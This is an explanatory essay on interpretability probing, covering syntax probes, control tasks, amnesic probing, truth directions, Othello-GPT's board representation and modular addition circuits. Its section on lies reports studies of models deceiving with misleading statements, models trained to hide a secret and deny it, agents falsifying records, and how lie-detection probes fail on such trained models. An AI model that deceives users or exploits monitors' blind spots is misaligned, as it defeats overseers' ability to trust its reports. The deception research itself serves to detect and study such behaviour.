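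Hewitt and Manning acknowledge that a more complex probe would almost certainly parse better, but they wanted to test the stricter claim that the distances between all pairs of words are built into the geometry of the activations. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the same work, notes that such a study can only show whether a model encodes syntax in a form the chosen probe can extract, not whether the model has learned syntax. The probe is still in use. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) fits a 64-dimensional version to every layer of the models it studies. But *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) says it was still unclear whether these probes find abstract syntax or rely on statistical shortcuts.

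### Control tasks and selectivity

Some of the skill may have been learned by the probe, since it was trained on tens of thousands of parse trees and BERT was trained on none. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They trained probes to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo's first layer. They then created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "table" might count as an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label.

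They defined selectivity as the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo, because the probe can learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 neurons raised the selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. On a harder task, finding each word's parent in the parse tree, a probe with a large hidden layer did slightly worse on the real labels (92.3%) than on the arbitrary ones (93.0%).

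Selectivity can also change which layer of a model seems the better place to look for parts of speech. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which would help the probe because many words nearly always have the same part of speech. The same linear probe reached 96.3% on an untrained network, so 97% accuracy alone is very weak evidence that ELMo learned grammar from context.

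*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on the control task must come from the probe alone. The probing method it studied looked highly selective on its other tests but scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, which would have made it the least selective method in the comparison. The objection seems right to me as far as it goes, because the activations carry the identity of the word and the random labels depend only on that. Selectivity is best understood as a check on one shortcut, memorising words, and other properties need other checks.

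*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes such a check for states taken from a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether patching with a given state will succeed. Because states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The study scores the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. In the layers the paper focuses on, all 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

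### Deleting what a probe can find

A selective probe may still find information that the network does not use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested for this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) by deleting such information from the activations BERT uses to predict words and checking whether BERT's behaviour changed.

To remove a direction *w* of length 1 from a state *h*, one subtracts the reading along it: *h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*. With *h* = (4, 1) and *w* = (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 3.2 and the new state is (2.08, −1.56), whose reading along *w* is zero. One deletion is rarely enough, because a new probe can usually detect the property along another direction. The team therefore trained a probe, deleted its directions and repeated the process until a linear probe did almost no better than always guessing the most common label.

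Any large deletion might damage a network, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94% before any deletion.

| Property deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion | Directions removed | Word prediction after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
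| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could easily find phrase boundaries, but when Elazar and colleagues deleted them, word prediction became very slightly better. They suggest that BERT may have used the information in earlier layers and no longer needed it at this point. BERT may still have needed it a little, though, because in these tests it could see the word it had to predict. When the team hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting the boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, somewhat more than random deletion did.

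The clearest evidence that BERT uses grammatical information comes from parts of speech, because deleting that information did far more damage than random deletion. The result for grammatical links is harder to interpret, because deleting them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in this version of BERT, and random deletion was nearly as destructive.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much deleting a property hurt BERT's predictions, with a rank correlation of about 0.09. Six properties are too few to measure a correlation well, but one that is easy to decode and does little harm when deleted is enough to show that easily decoded information need not matter to the prediction. The method deletes only what a linear probe can find, so BERT may still be able to use a property if it also stores it in a nonlinear form.

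### True and false statements

Probing for truth is more appealing than probing for grammar. A language model may write a falsehood because it lacks better information, or even though its activations mark the statement as false. A probe that could distinguish these cases would work as a kind of lie detector.

Azaria and Mitchell tried to build one in 2023 by training probes on true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, then testing each probe on a topic it had not seen. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for a version of Meta's LLaMA model. The probes correctly classified about 82% of unseen statements about science. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated those statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than chance. Adding the original science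 statements and negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53% and 60%.

A score well below 50% means the probe was detecting something that correlated with truth in plain sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. This may have been how closely the words are associated, since "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together whether or not the sentence contains "not".

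Levinstein and Herrmann also tried a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search. It looks for a probe that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1, with one of them close to 1 and the other close to 0. Their probes satisfied these requirements almost perfectly and were right between 50% and 57% of the time. Most had simply learned to detect whether a sentence contained a negation. There is a deeper difficulty, too, because consistency does not pick out truth. For any statement *x* and any property *P*,

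Pr(*x* is true and has *P*) + Pr(*x* is false or lacks *P*) = 1

so a probe for "true and commonly believed" can be just as consistent as a probe for "true".

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied the problem of negation. They wrote simple statements that were clearly true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", with matching sets of negations and opposites. Based on patching experiments on LLaMA-2, they trained their probes on the hidden state at the punctuation ending each statement.

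They also used a simpler probe. Its direction is the average state for true statements minus the average state for false ones:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

The difference of averages can point in a different direction from the fitted *w*. Suppose truth moves a state along (1, 0), while topic moves it back and forth along (1, 1). Fitting will give something like (1, −1), because topic has no effect on the reading along that direction. This direction sorts statements well but poorly describes how truth changes the state. The difference of averages gives (1, 0), as long as each topic is equally common among true and false statements.

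Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on number comparisons ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, these probes were over 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words, a much harder test than new sentences from the same template. They also trained probes on text that made no factual claims but ended in a likely or unlikely word. On some negated statements, where the true version tends to be the less likely text, these probes did worse than chance at telling true from false. So the models encode something related to truth beyond how likely the text is.

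To test whether the models use it, Marks and Tegmark added θ to the state above a false Spanish statement and asked the model to label the statement TRUE or FALSE. They compared D, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, before and after:

effect = (D for shifted false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D is −0.8 for false statements, +0.8 for true ones and +0.4 for false ones after the shift, the effect is 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75. An effect of 1 means the model labels the shifted false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones.

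In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-averages direction computed from statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85, while the fitted probe's direction from the same statements had an effect of only 0.33. The two kinds of probe were about equally accurate at classifying the Spanish statements. Elazar and colleagues had found, across different properties, that how well a property can be decoded is a poor guide to whether the model uses it. The same is true here of two directions for a single property.

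One result complicates the claim that the direction stands for truth. The direction found using likely and unlikely text also had an effect of 0.70, although its probe was bad at separating true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark think this may be because true Spanish statements in their test are nearly always the more probable ones. If so, the test can't fully separate truth from plausibility, and the evidence that the models distinguish the two comes mainly from the transfer tests.

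Marks and Tegmark also accept that they can't distinguish truth from closely related properties, such as being commonly believed or verifiable. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that this problem is hard to avoid with labelled data. To label statements correctly, researchers have to choose clear and settled ones, and for those statements truth and common belief coincide.

Even a perfectly accurate probe might not be reading the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. This person can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or invest by them. Marks and Tegmark's interventions partly address this concern, since the model did label statements according to the direction. But labelling statements TRUE or FALSE is an unusual task, and the experiment doesn't show whether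 the model uses the same direction when it answers an ordinary question.

### Lies in current models

A probe for deception has a different target from a probe for truth. A model can say something false without lying if it has the facts wrong, and it can deceive without saying anything false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false. A person selling a damaged car might do the same by saying "I've never crashed it" when a friend has.

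Probes can still score highly. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate deceptive arguments from honest ones. Accuracy was at chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% in models with more than 7 billion, and over 90% in versions trained to reason. They also deleted directions one after another, much as Elazar and colleagues had, and found from 20 to nearly 100 directions that encoded deception, depending on the model. Two probes could therefore rely on different directions, both do well on one dataset, and disagree on the next. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) favours separate probes for particular kinds of deception.

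High accuracy is also less useful when lies are rare, because most alarms can be false. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification in the records of AI agents at work. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, which is close to perfect. But when the threshold was set so that 2% of harmless turns raised a false alarm, it caught 56.8% of the records with falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. If 100 out of 10,000 single-turn records contained falsification, the probe at the 2% setting would catch about 57 of them and raise about 198 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in four would be real. Real records have many turns, so each harmless record has more chances to raise a false alarm.

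The set-up also limits the conclusion because Google's Gemini produced the records, while the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed them. The probe detected signs of falsification in the text GLM processed. This may be useful for auditing, but it is not evidence that Gemini had an internal state marking its own dishonesty.

The most demanding test so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) first checked a result from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false positives. The released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a response by its average score. After Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

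They then ran the same kind of probe on 31 open models with up to a trillion parameters. They instructed the models to lie about trivia they could answer correctly. They also tested a new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie in the last message?" Both probes tended to work better on more capable models.

Models that lie because someone told them to may be an easy case, so Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to keep a secret. One treats every user as a woman. When a user asks it to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it writes "je suis allée", the feminine form, but if asked directly, it denies having any view about the user's gender.

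On models like these, the probes did much worse. The team measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, where 0.5 is chance. The older probe fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on trained ones, and the new probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks lies above honest answers without using a fixed threshold, fell less, to 0.75 for both. This suggests that the older probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but the threshold set on ordinary text was wrong for these models.

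The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. When the team only instructed an ordinary model to keep the gender secret, rather than training it to, the older probe was already close to chance, while the new one still scored 0.85. Apparently the older probe can't detect this style of lying at all, and the new one stops working when the model has been trained to lie.

A low score is also hard to interpret, because a model trained to say that the sky is green may not be lying. It may have come to encode the sky as green, or it may be producing the words by reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models used in earlier studies and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They checked their own models by reading the written reasoning, where the secret appears openly. But showing that a model believes the opposite of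 its answer is itself a form of lie detection, so any test of this kind is limited to lies that somebody can already detect by other means. Selecting models by their written reasoning also favours detectors that read it. Another language model judging the full transcript scored 0.82, the best result on the trained models, partly because of this selection.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors may help as one tool among several in an audit, but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

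### When the probe and the facts disagree

A probe alone provides evidence only about Harding's first condition for representation, that a model's internal states carry information about a property. The second condition is that the model uses this information. Elazar and colleagues tested for use by deleting directions from the internal states, and Marks and Tegmark did so by shifting the states along directions.

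Probes have trouble testing the third condition, that the state can be wrong, and higher accuracy won't fix this. When a probe reads "true" for a false statement, the model's state may be mistaken, or the probe may have misread a correct state. The same doubt applies to the 17.5% of links that the structural probe fails to recover from BERT-large. Because researchers train probes to match the facts, they normally count every disagreement as a failure of the probe, but some could be the model's own errors, which are the cases needed to test the third condition.

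Marks and Tegmark made the model label false statements TRUE by shifting its internal states, but this means they introduced the error themselves. A better case would be a mistake that the model makes on its own and that disappears when researchers correct its state, as in Harding's test with "waltzes". Such cases are easier to find where the facts are simple and researchers can compute them exactly, as in a board game.

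## A model trained on Othello moves and its record of the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player who can't do this passes, and the game ends when neither player can move.

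Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of Othello moves. The model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. Its input does not include the board, the colours or the rules, and does not indicate which squares are neighbours. The main training set held 20 million games in which a program picked legal moves at random, so the model had no strategy to learn and could do no better than spread its probability evenly over the legal moves.

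On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves. None of the test games were in its training data, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the discs, which depend on every capture so far. A model this accurate might therefore keep track of the board. Othello-GPT became a test case in a wider dispute about whether language models have "world models". The phrase covers at least three claims: that researchers can decode the board from the activations, that the model uses this encoding to predict moves, and that it has a general model of the game that it would draw on in other tasks. The evidence is strong for the first two claims and mixed for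 the third.

### Decoding the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. These are the lowest error rates they found at any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

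The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, so Li and colleagues concluded that any encoding of the board was not a simple linear one. The probe with a hidden layer did very well, but it might have computed the board itself, a worry that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises and that also motivates control tasks. This is less likely because the same probe did badly on the untrained network, whose activations also carry information about the moves. But training could have made the moves easier for the probe to use without the network working out any captures.

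Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this doubt by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to label each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. At the best layer, these probes were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 75.0% for linear probes trained on black and white.

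Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the labels "mine" and "yours" and the labels "black" and "white". A linear probe can't, even if the activations are +1 along one direction for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and +1 along another when black is to move and −1 when white is.

| Player to move | Disc | Reading for owner | Reading for turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 |
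| White | Black | −1 | −1 |
| Black | White | −1 | +1 |
| White | White | +1 | −1 |

A disc is black when the two readings multiply to +1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the readings. The readings for the two kinds of black disc average to (0, 0), and so do those for the two kinds of white disc, so no straight line can separate black from white. A probe with a hidden layer can learn to combine the readings nonlinearly, which would explain why it succeeded with the original labels.

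The model's attention heads also fit the new labels. Nanda and colleagues found that some heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, shows how little the score of about 75% had meant. He asked how well a linear classifier could predict the board from a record of who had played on each square and when, with no captures worked out. For black and white, this classifier reached 76.2%, slightly better than the 74.5% of his linear probe on Othello-GPT. For "mine" and "yours", it reached 80.3% and the probe reached 98.6%. The probe therefore covered most of the distance between the simple record and a perfect score:

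(0.986 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803) ≈ 0.93

The first linear probes failed with one particular choice of labels, black and white. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so "mine" and "yours" are more useful labels for predicting legal moves, even though black and white seem natural to someone looking at a board. Nanda and colleagues also give the example of a neuron whose activation equals the squared distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear encoding of distance, or a linear encoding of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation.

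No general method exists for finding the right labels in advance, and even labels that work may leave something out. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) point out in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* that using a separate probe for each square does not reflect that squares and colours are distinct concepts. They looked for structure that the separate directions share.

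Other researchers have reproduced the basic finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. But their alignment scores compare the models' features with one another, so the scores are only indirect evidence that the features match the real board.

### Editing the board

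To test whether Othello-GPT uses the encoding, Li and colleagues changed it and looked at the predicted moves. They took a partial game, chose one square and altered the activations until the probe with a hidden layer reported a disc of the other colour there. Each step of the edit was

*x*′ = *x* − *α* × ∂*L*/∂*x*

where *x* is the list of activations at the latest move, *L* is the probe's loss for the altered board and *α* is a small step size. Training uses the same calculus to adjust weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the activations change. One edit was not enough, because the next layer could draw on unedited activations and restore the original disc. The team therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards.

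For an altered board with *N* legal moves, the researchers compared those moves with the model's *N* most probable moves, counting the illegal moves the model included and the legal ones it missed. They tested 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. Nanda and colleagues later ran the same kind of test with a simpler edit, adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at every layer.

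| Edit | Average errors if the model ignores the edit | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Each illegal move on the model's list takes the place of a legal one, so every mistake counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors per board therefore means that the list was entirely correct for at least 94% of the boards.

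This is much stronger evidence than the probe scores. The team chose the edits only to change the probe's output, and the model's predicted moves then changed as the rules of Othello require. The results on unreachable boards are the most impressive, because the model can't have learned the legal moves for those boards from its training games. The simpler edit also answers the worry that a powerful probe might compute the board itself, since adding a fixed direction leaves little room for that.

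Li and colleagues also used the edits to map which squares mattered to a prediction. They changed each encoded disc in turn and recorded how far the probability of a chosen move fell. In the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the model trained on championship games, as one would expect if it had learned something about good play.

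The model probably has other ways to find legal moves besides its encoding of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the correct moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the correct board, and more often as the game goes on. With few empty squares left, simpler cues may be enough, such as whether the opponent's discs surround a square. Yet editing the encoded board after the thirtieth move still worked, with 0.112 errors on average against 1.988 without the edit. The model may use a quick method first and then refine the result with the encoded board.

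These edits are also relevant to Harding's third condition for representation, since the model acts on an encoded board that disagrees with the moves played, although here too the researchers introduced the error.

Othello-GPT itself makes mistakes. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58. This is compatible with an error rate of 0.01%, because the error rate counts only the model's top prediction. They also trained probes that distinguish legal moves from several kinds of illegal ones, but left causal tests to future work.

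Positions after a pass may suit such a test, because the input doesn't mark passes. Garg found that the model's top prediction was legal in 99.94% of all positions but in only 98.67% of those after a pass. If the model sometimes misses a pass, it should encode every disc as belonging to the wrong player, and its illegal move should be one that is legal for the opponent. Cao and colleagues already treat moves of this kind as a separate class. Researchers could swap "mine" and "yours" in the activations and see whether the mistake disappears.

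### Many local rules

A model can track the board accurately without a compact procedure for updating it. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) looked for such a procedure and found many rules that each cover a small part of the board. In one rule, if a player has just placed a disc on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the model shifts its encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This shift is often right, but when B4 or C4 should stay "mine", later layers have to correct it.

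Lin and colleagues found similar specialisation in the step from board to legal moves. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal. For about three quarters of these patterns, they found neurons in the fifth to seventh layers that fire almost exactly when one of a small group of patterns is present. Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which helps because corner squares are never available at the start. Their best guess was that the model's whole algorithm is a collection of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that the model also contains a single succinct algorithm.

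Readers of their report objected that any good solution might look like this in a transformer. A person updates the board one move at a time, for up to 60 moves, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. A layer can't use results from later layers, even those computed at earlier moves, so the model can't work out each board from the finished version of the previous one. It has to run many checks in parallel, and even an ordinary program for finding legal moves becomes a long series of local checks when run. This seems a good reason not to treat local rules as evidence against a board model. The rules that Lin and colleagues describe are partly rules for computing the board, so they explain how the encoding comes about.

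These findings count more against the idea that the model contains the rules of Othello in a general form. Othello-GPT seems to have separate neurons for separate places on the board, whereas a person who learns to trap discs on one row can do it on every row.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, measured how well such rules describe individual neurons. They fitted a short decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron. In one layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons that matched one pattern making a move legal. For moves outside the central sixteen squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.76% of the positions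 where a different pattern did.

The effect is specific, but the move kept much of its probability in most positions, so other mechanisms must contribute. Singh and colleagues mention that these may include circuits, described in Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), that carry changes of ownership across the whole game and do not fit local rules.

### What carries over to other tasks

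The training data also affects how much structure a model learns. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) had the two models of Li and colleagues play out games, but replaced some of the models' moves with other legal ones. The model trained on random games continued almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed at once.

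Cao and colleagues take this as a warning that a model can predict legal moves and encode the board almost perfectly while relying on memorised statistics. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) also warns that probes may wrongly suggest that a world model is sound. The warning is reasonable, but the championship model is a weak example because, in the original tests, 5.17% of its top predictions were illegal and the best probe misread 9.4% of the board squares.

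Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, proposed a different test, which examines what a model learns when it is trained further on a new task. They contrasted Kepler, who could predict the orbits of planets, with Newton, whose laws explained the orbits and also applied to new problems. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until its predictions were nearly perfect, then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. The formula that best described the forces it predicted was nonsensical and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

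In the Othello test, researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the model further on 100 examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the model relies on the board when it learns a new task, it should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and often give different answers for different boards. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than that of an uninformative model.

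| Transformer | Same answer for the same board | Different answers for different boards |
|---|---|---|
| No previous training | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained on Othello moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Learning to predict Othello moves gave the model no advantage on the first measure and made it worse on the second. It was especially likely to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves, and on these the second score fell to 0.458. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such models tend to recover only enough of the board to work out the legal moves.

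This doesn't contradict the editing experiments, which concern the task a model was trained on. It does count against the claim that the board becomes the model's natural starting point for anything new, but the same study also contains evidence for that claim. Earlier training on Othello raised the transformers' accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% when they were trained to judge whether black or white had more discs, and from 85.5% to 96.5% when they were trained to judge whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half. Both answers depend on the board and are of little use for finding legal moves, so the model must have carried over more than a list of those moves.

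The random labels may also be an unusually hard test, because similar boards get unrelated labels and all the test positions come from the first ten moves of a game. A model trained to predict moves may also represent the board accurately in its middle layers but mostly represent legal moves in its last layer, where further training can use them most easily. Othello-GPT shows a slight tendency in this direction. The probe with a hidden layer misclassified 1.7% of squares after the seventh layer and 4.6% after the eighth. The later study used a different, larger transformer, so this explanation of its results is only a guess.

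In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single models on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost two trapped discs in a line, and in another it removes trapped discs from the board. Directions that probes found for one game could edit the model's record of the board in the other almost as well as that game's own directions. They also paired ordinary Othello with a version that scrambles the names of the squares. The directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03, but a single rotation at each layer raised this to 0.98. The same procedure gave 0.68 for random directions.

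So the encoding of the board is not specific to one set of rules or names. But these models had trained on both games in each pair, so the experiment doesn't show that a model trained on one game would learn another more easily.

Part of the remaining dispute is over what "world model" and "understand" mean. Chawla and colleagues use "world model" for any internal representation from which the state of the world can be reconstructed, and Othello-GPT clearly has one in this sense. The AI researcher Andrew Ng went further in 2023, citing the Othello work as support for the claim that language models build world models and, with qualifications, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts this if understanding means using a representation, as the experiments established that Othello-GPT does within the domain they tested. But a system can reason well with a map it has acquired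 and still be unable to acquire another, so success at Othello is not evidence of a general ability to learn world models.

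## How a small network adds numbers modulo 113

Lin and colleagues did not find a compact procedure in Othello-GPT. Such procedures are easier to find when the task is simpler and the network is smaller. Addition modulo 113 is ordinary addition, except that the count returns to 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. So 100 + 30 gives 17, because 130 − 113 = 17.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and worked out its method in unusual detail. The network has four attention heads and 512 neurons. It reads *a*, *b* and an equals sign, then scores each of the 113 possible answers. Each number is an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 17 comes after 16.

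There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The team trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. It soon memorised the training questions, answering all of them correctly but doing badly on the test questions. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

### The algorithm, with 100 + 30 as the example

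The trained network places the numbers around five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* is at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, so adding 1 moves the point *k*/113 of a full turn.

First, the network looks up the position of each input on each circle, as a cosine and a sine. The attention heads and neurons then combine the two positions, in effect using two identities from school trigonometry:

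cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Finally, the output weights compare the result with every candidate answer *c*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because a full turn around a circle leads back to the same point.

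Take frequency 14. The number 100 sits 1,400/113 turns from the start, which is 12 full turns plus 140.2 degrees, and 30 sits at 258.1 degrees. Their cosines are −0.77 and −0.21, and their sines are 0.64 and −0.98. The two identities give

cosine: (−0.77)(−0.21) − (0.64)(−0.98) = 0.16 + 0.63 = 0.79

sine: (0.64)(−0.21) + (−0.77)(−0.98) = −0.13 + 0.75 = 0.62

These are the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees, the angle of 17 on this circle. The score for 17 is therefore 0.79 × 0.79 + 0.62 × 0.62, which equals 1 except for rounding error.

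In principle, one circle is enough. But 8 steps of 14 make 112, just short of a full turn, so 25 sits right next to 17 on this circle and scores 0.998. The slightest error could reverse such a small lead. On the other circles, 25 is in different places. If all five count equally, the scores are:

| Candidate | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
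| 17 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 33 (the number 1 ties with it), so the lead grows from less than 0.002 to about 2.4.

### Evidence from the weights and from deletion

Nanda and colleagues found the circles with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a pattern as a sum of waves. A pattern over 113 numbers can contain waves of 56 different frequencies. Only six were significant in the numbers the network looks up for each input, and the later parts of the network used five of them.

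The weights that turn neuron activations into scores are just as regular. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, account for all but a remainder less than 0.55% of the size of the whole. Nanda and colleagues measured the neurons' activations along these directions and found that cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) explained 93% to 98% of the variation. This is strong evidence for the middle step, because the team took the directions from the output weights, and those weights alone do not force the activations to follow the formula for a sum.

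Most neurons fit the account too. For 433 of the 512, a short formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activation. The network produces over 1.4 million scores across all questions and candidate answers, and a weighted sum of five cosines explains 95% of their variation.

The team then deleted parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that uniform guessing would give. Removing everything except the five frequencies from the scores reduced the loss by 70%. That improvement is small in absolute terms, because the original loss was only 0.00000024, but if the account had omitted something important, deleting it should have raised the loss.

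*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues identified what the neurons compute but didn't explain how. A neuron only adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, so it can't directly multiply two cosines. The paper's explanation is that the neurons together perform a kind of numerical integration, which estimates an area by adding up many thin strips.

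*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can work in a simpler network without attention, trained on addition modulo 23. Each of the network's 512 neurons follows a wave of one frequency, shifted by an amount specific to that neuron. A single neuron gives a noisy indication of the answer, but the shifts are spread evenly around the circle, so the errors largely cancel when the network adds the neurons' contributions, as in a majority vote.

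### Gradual change beneath a sudden jump

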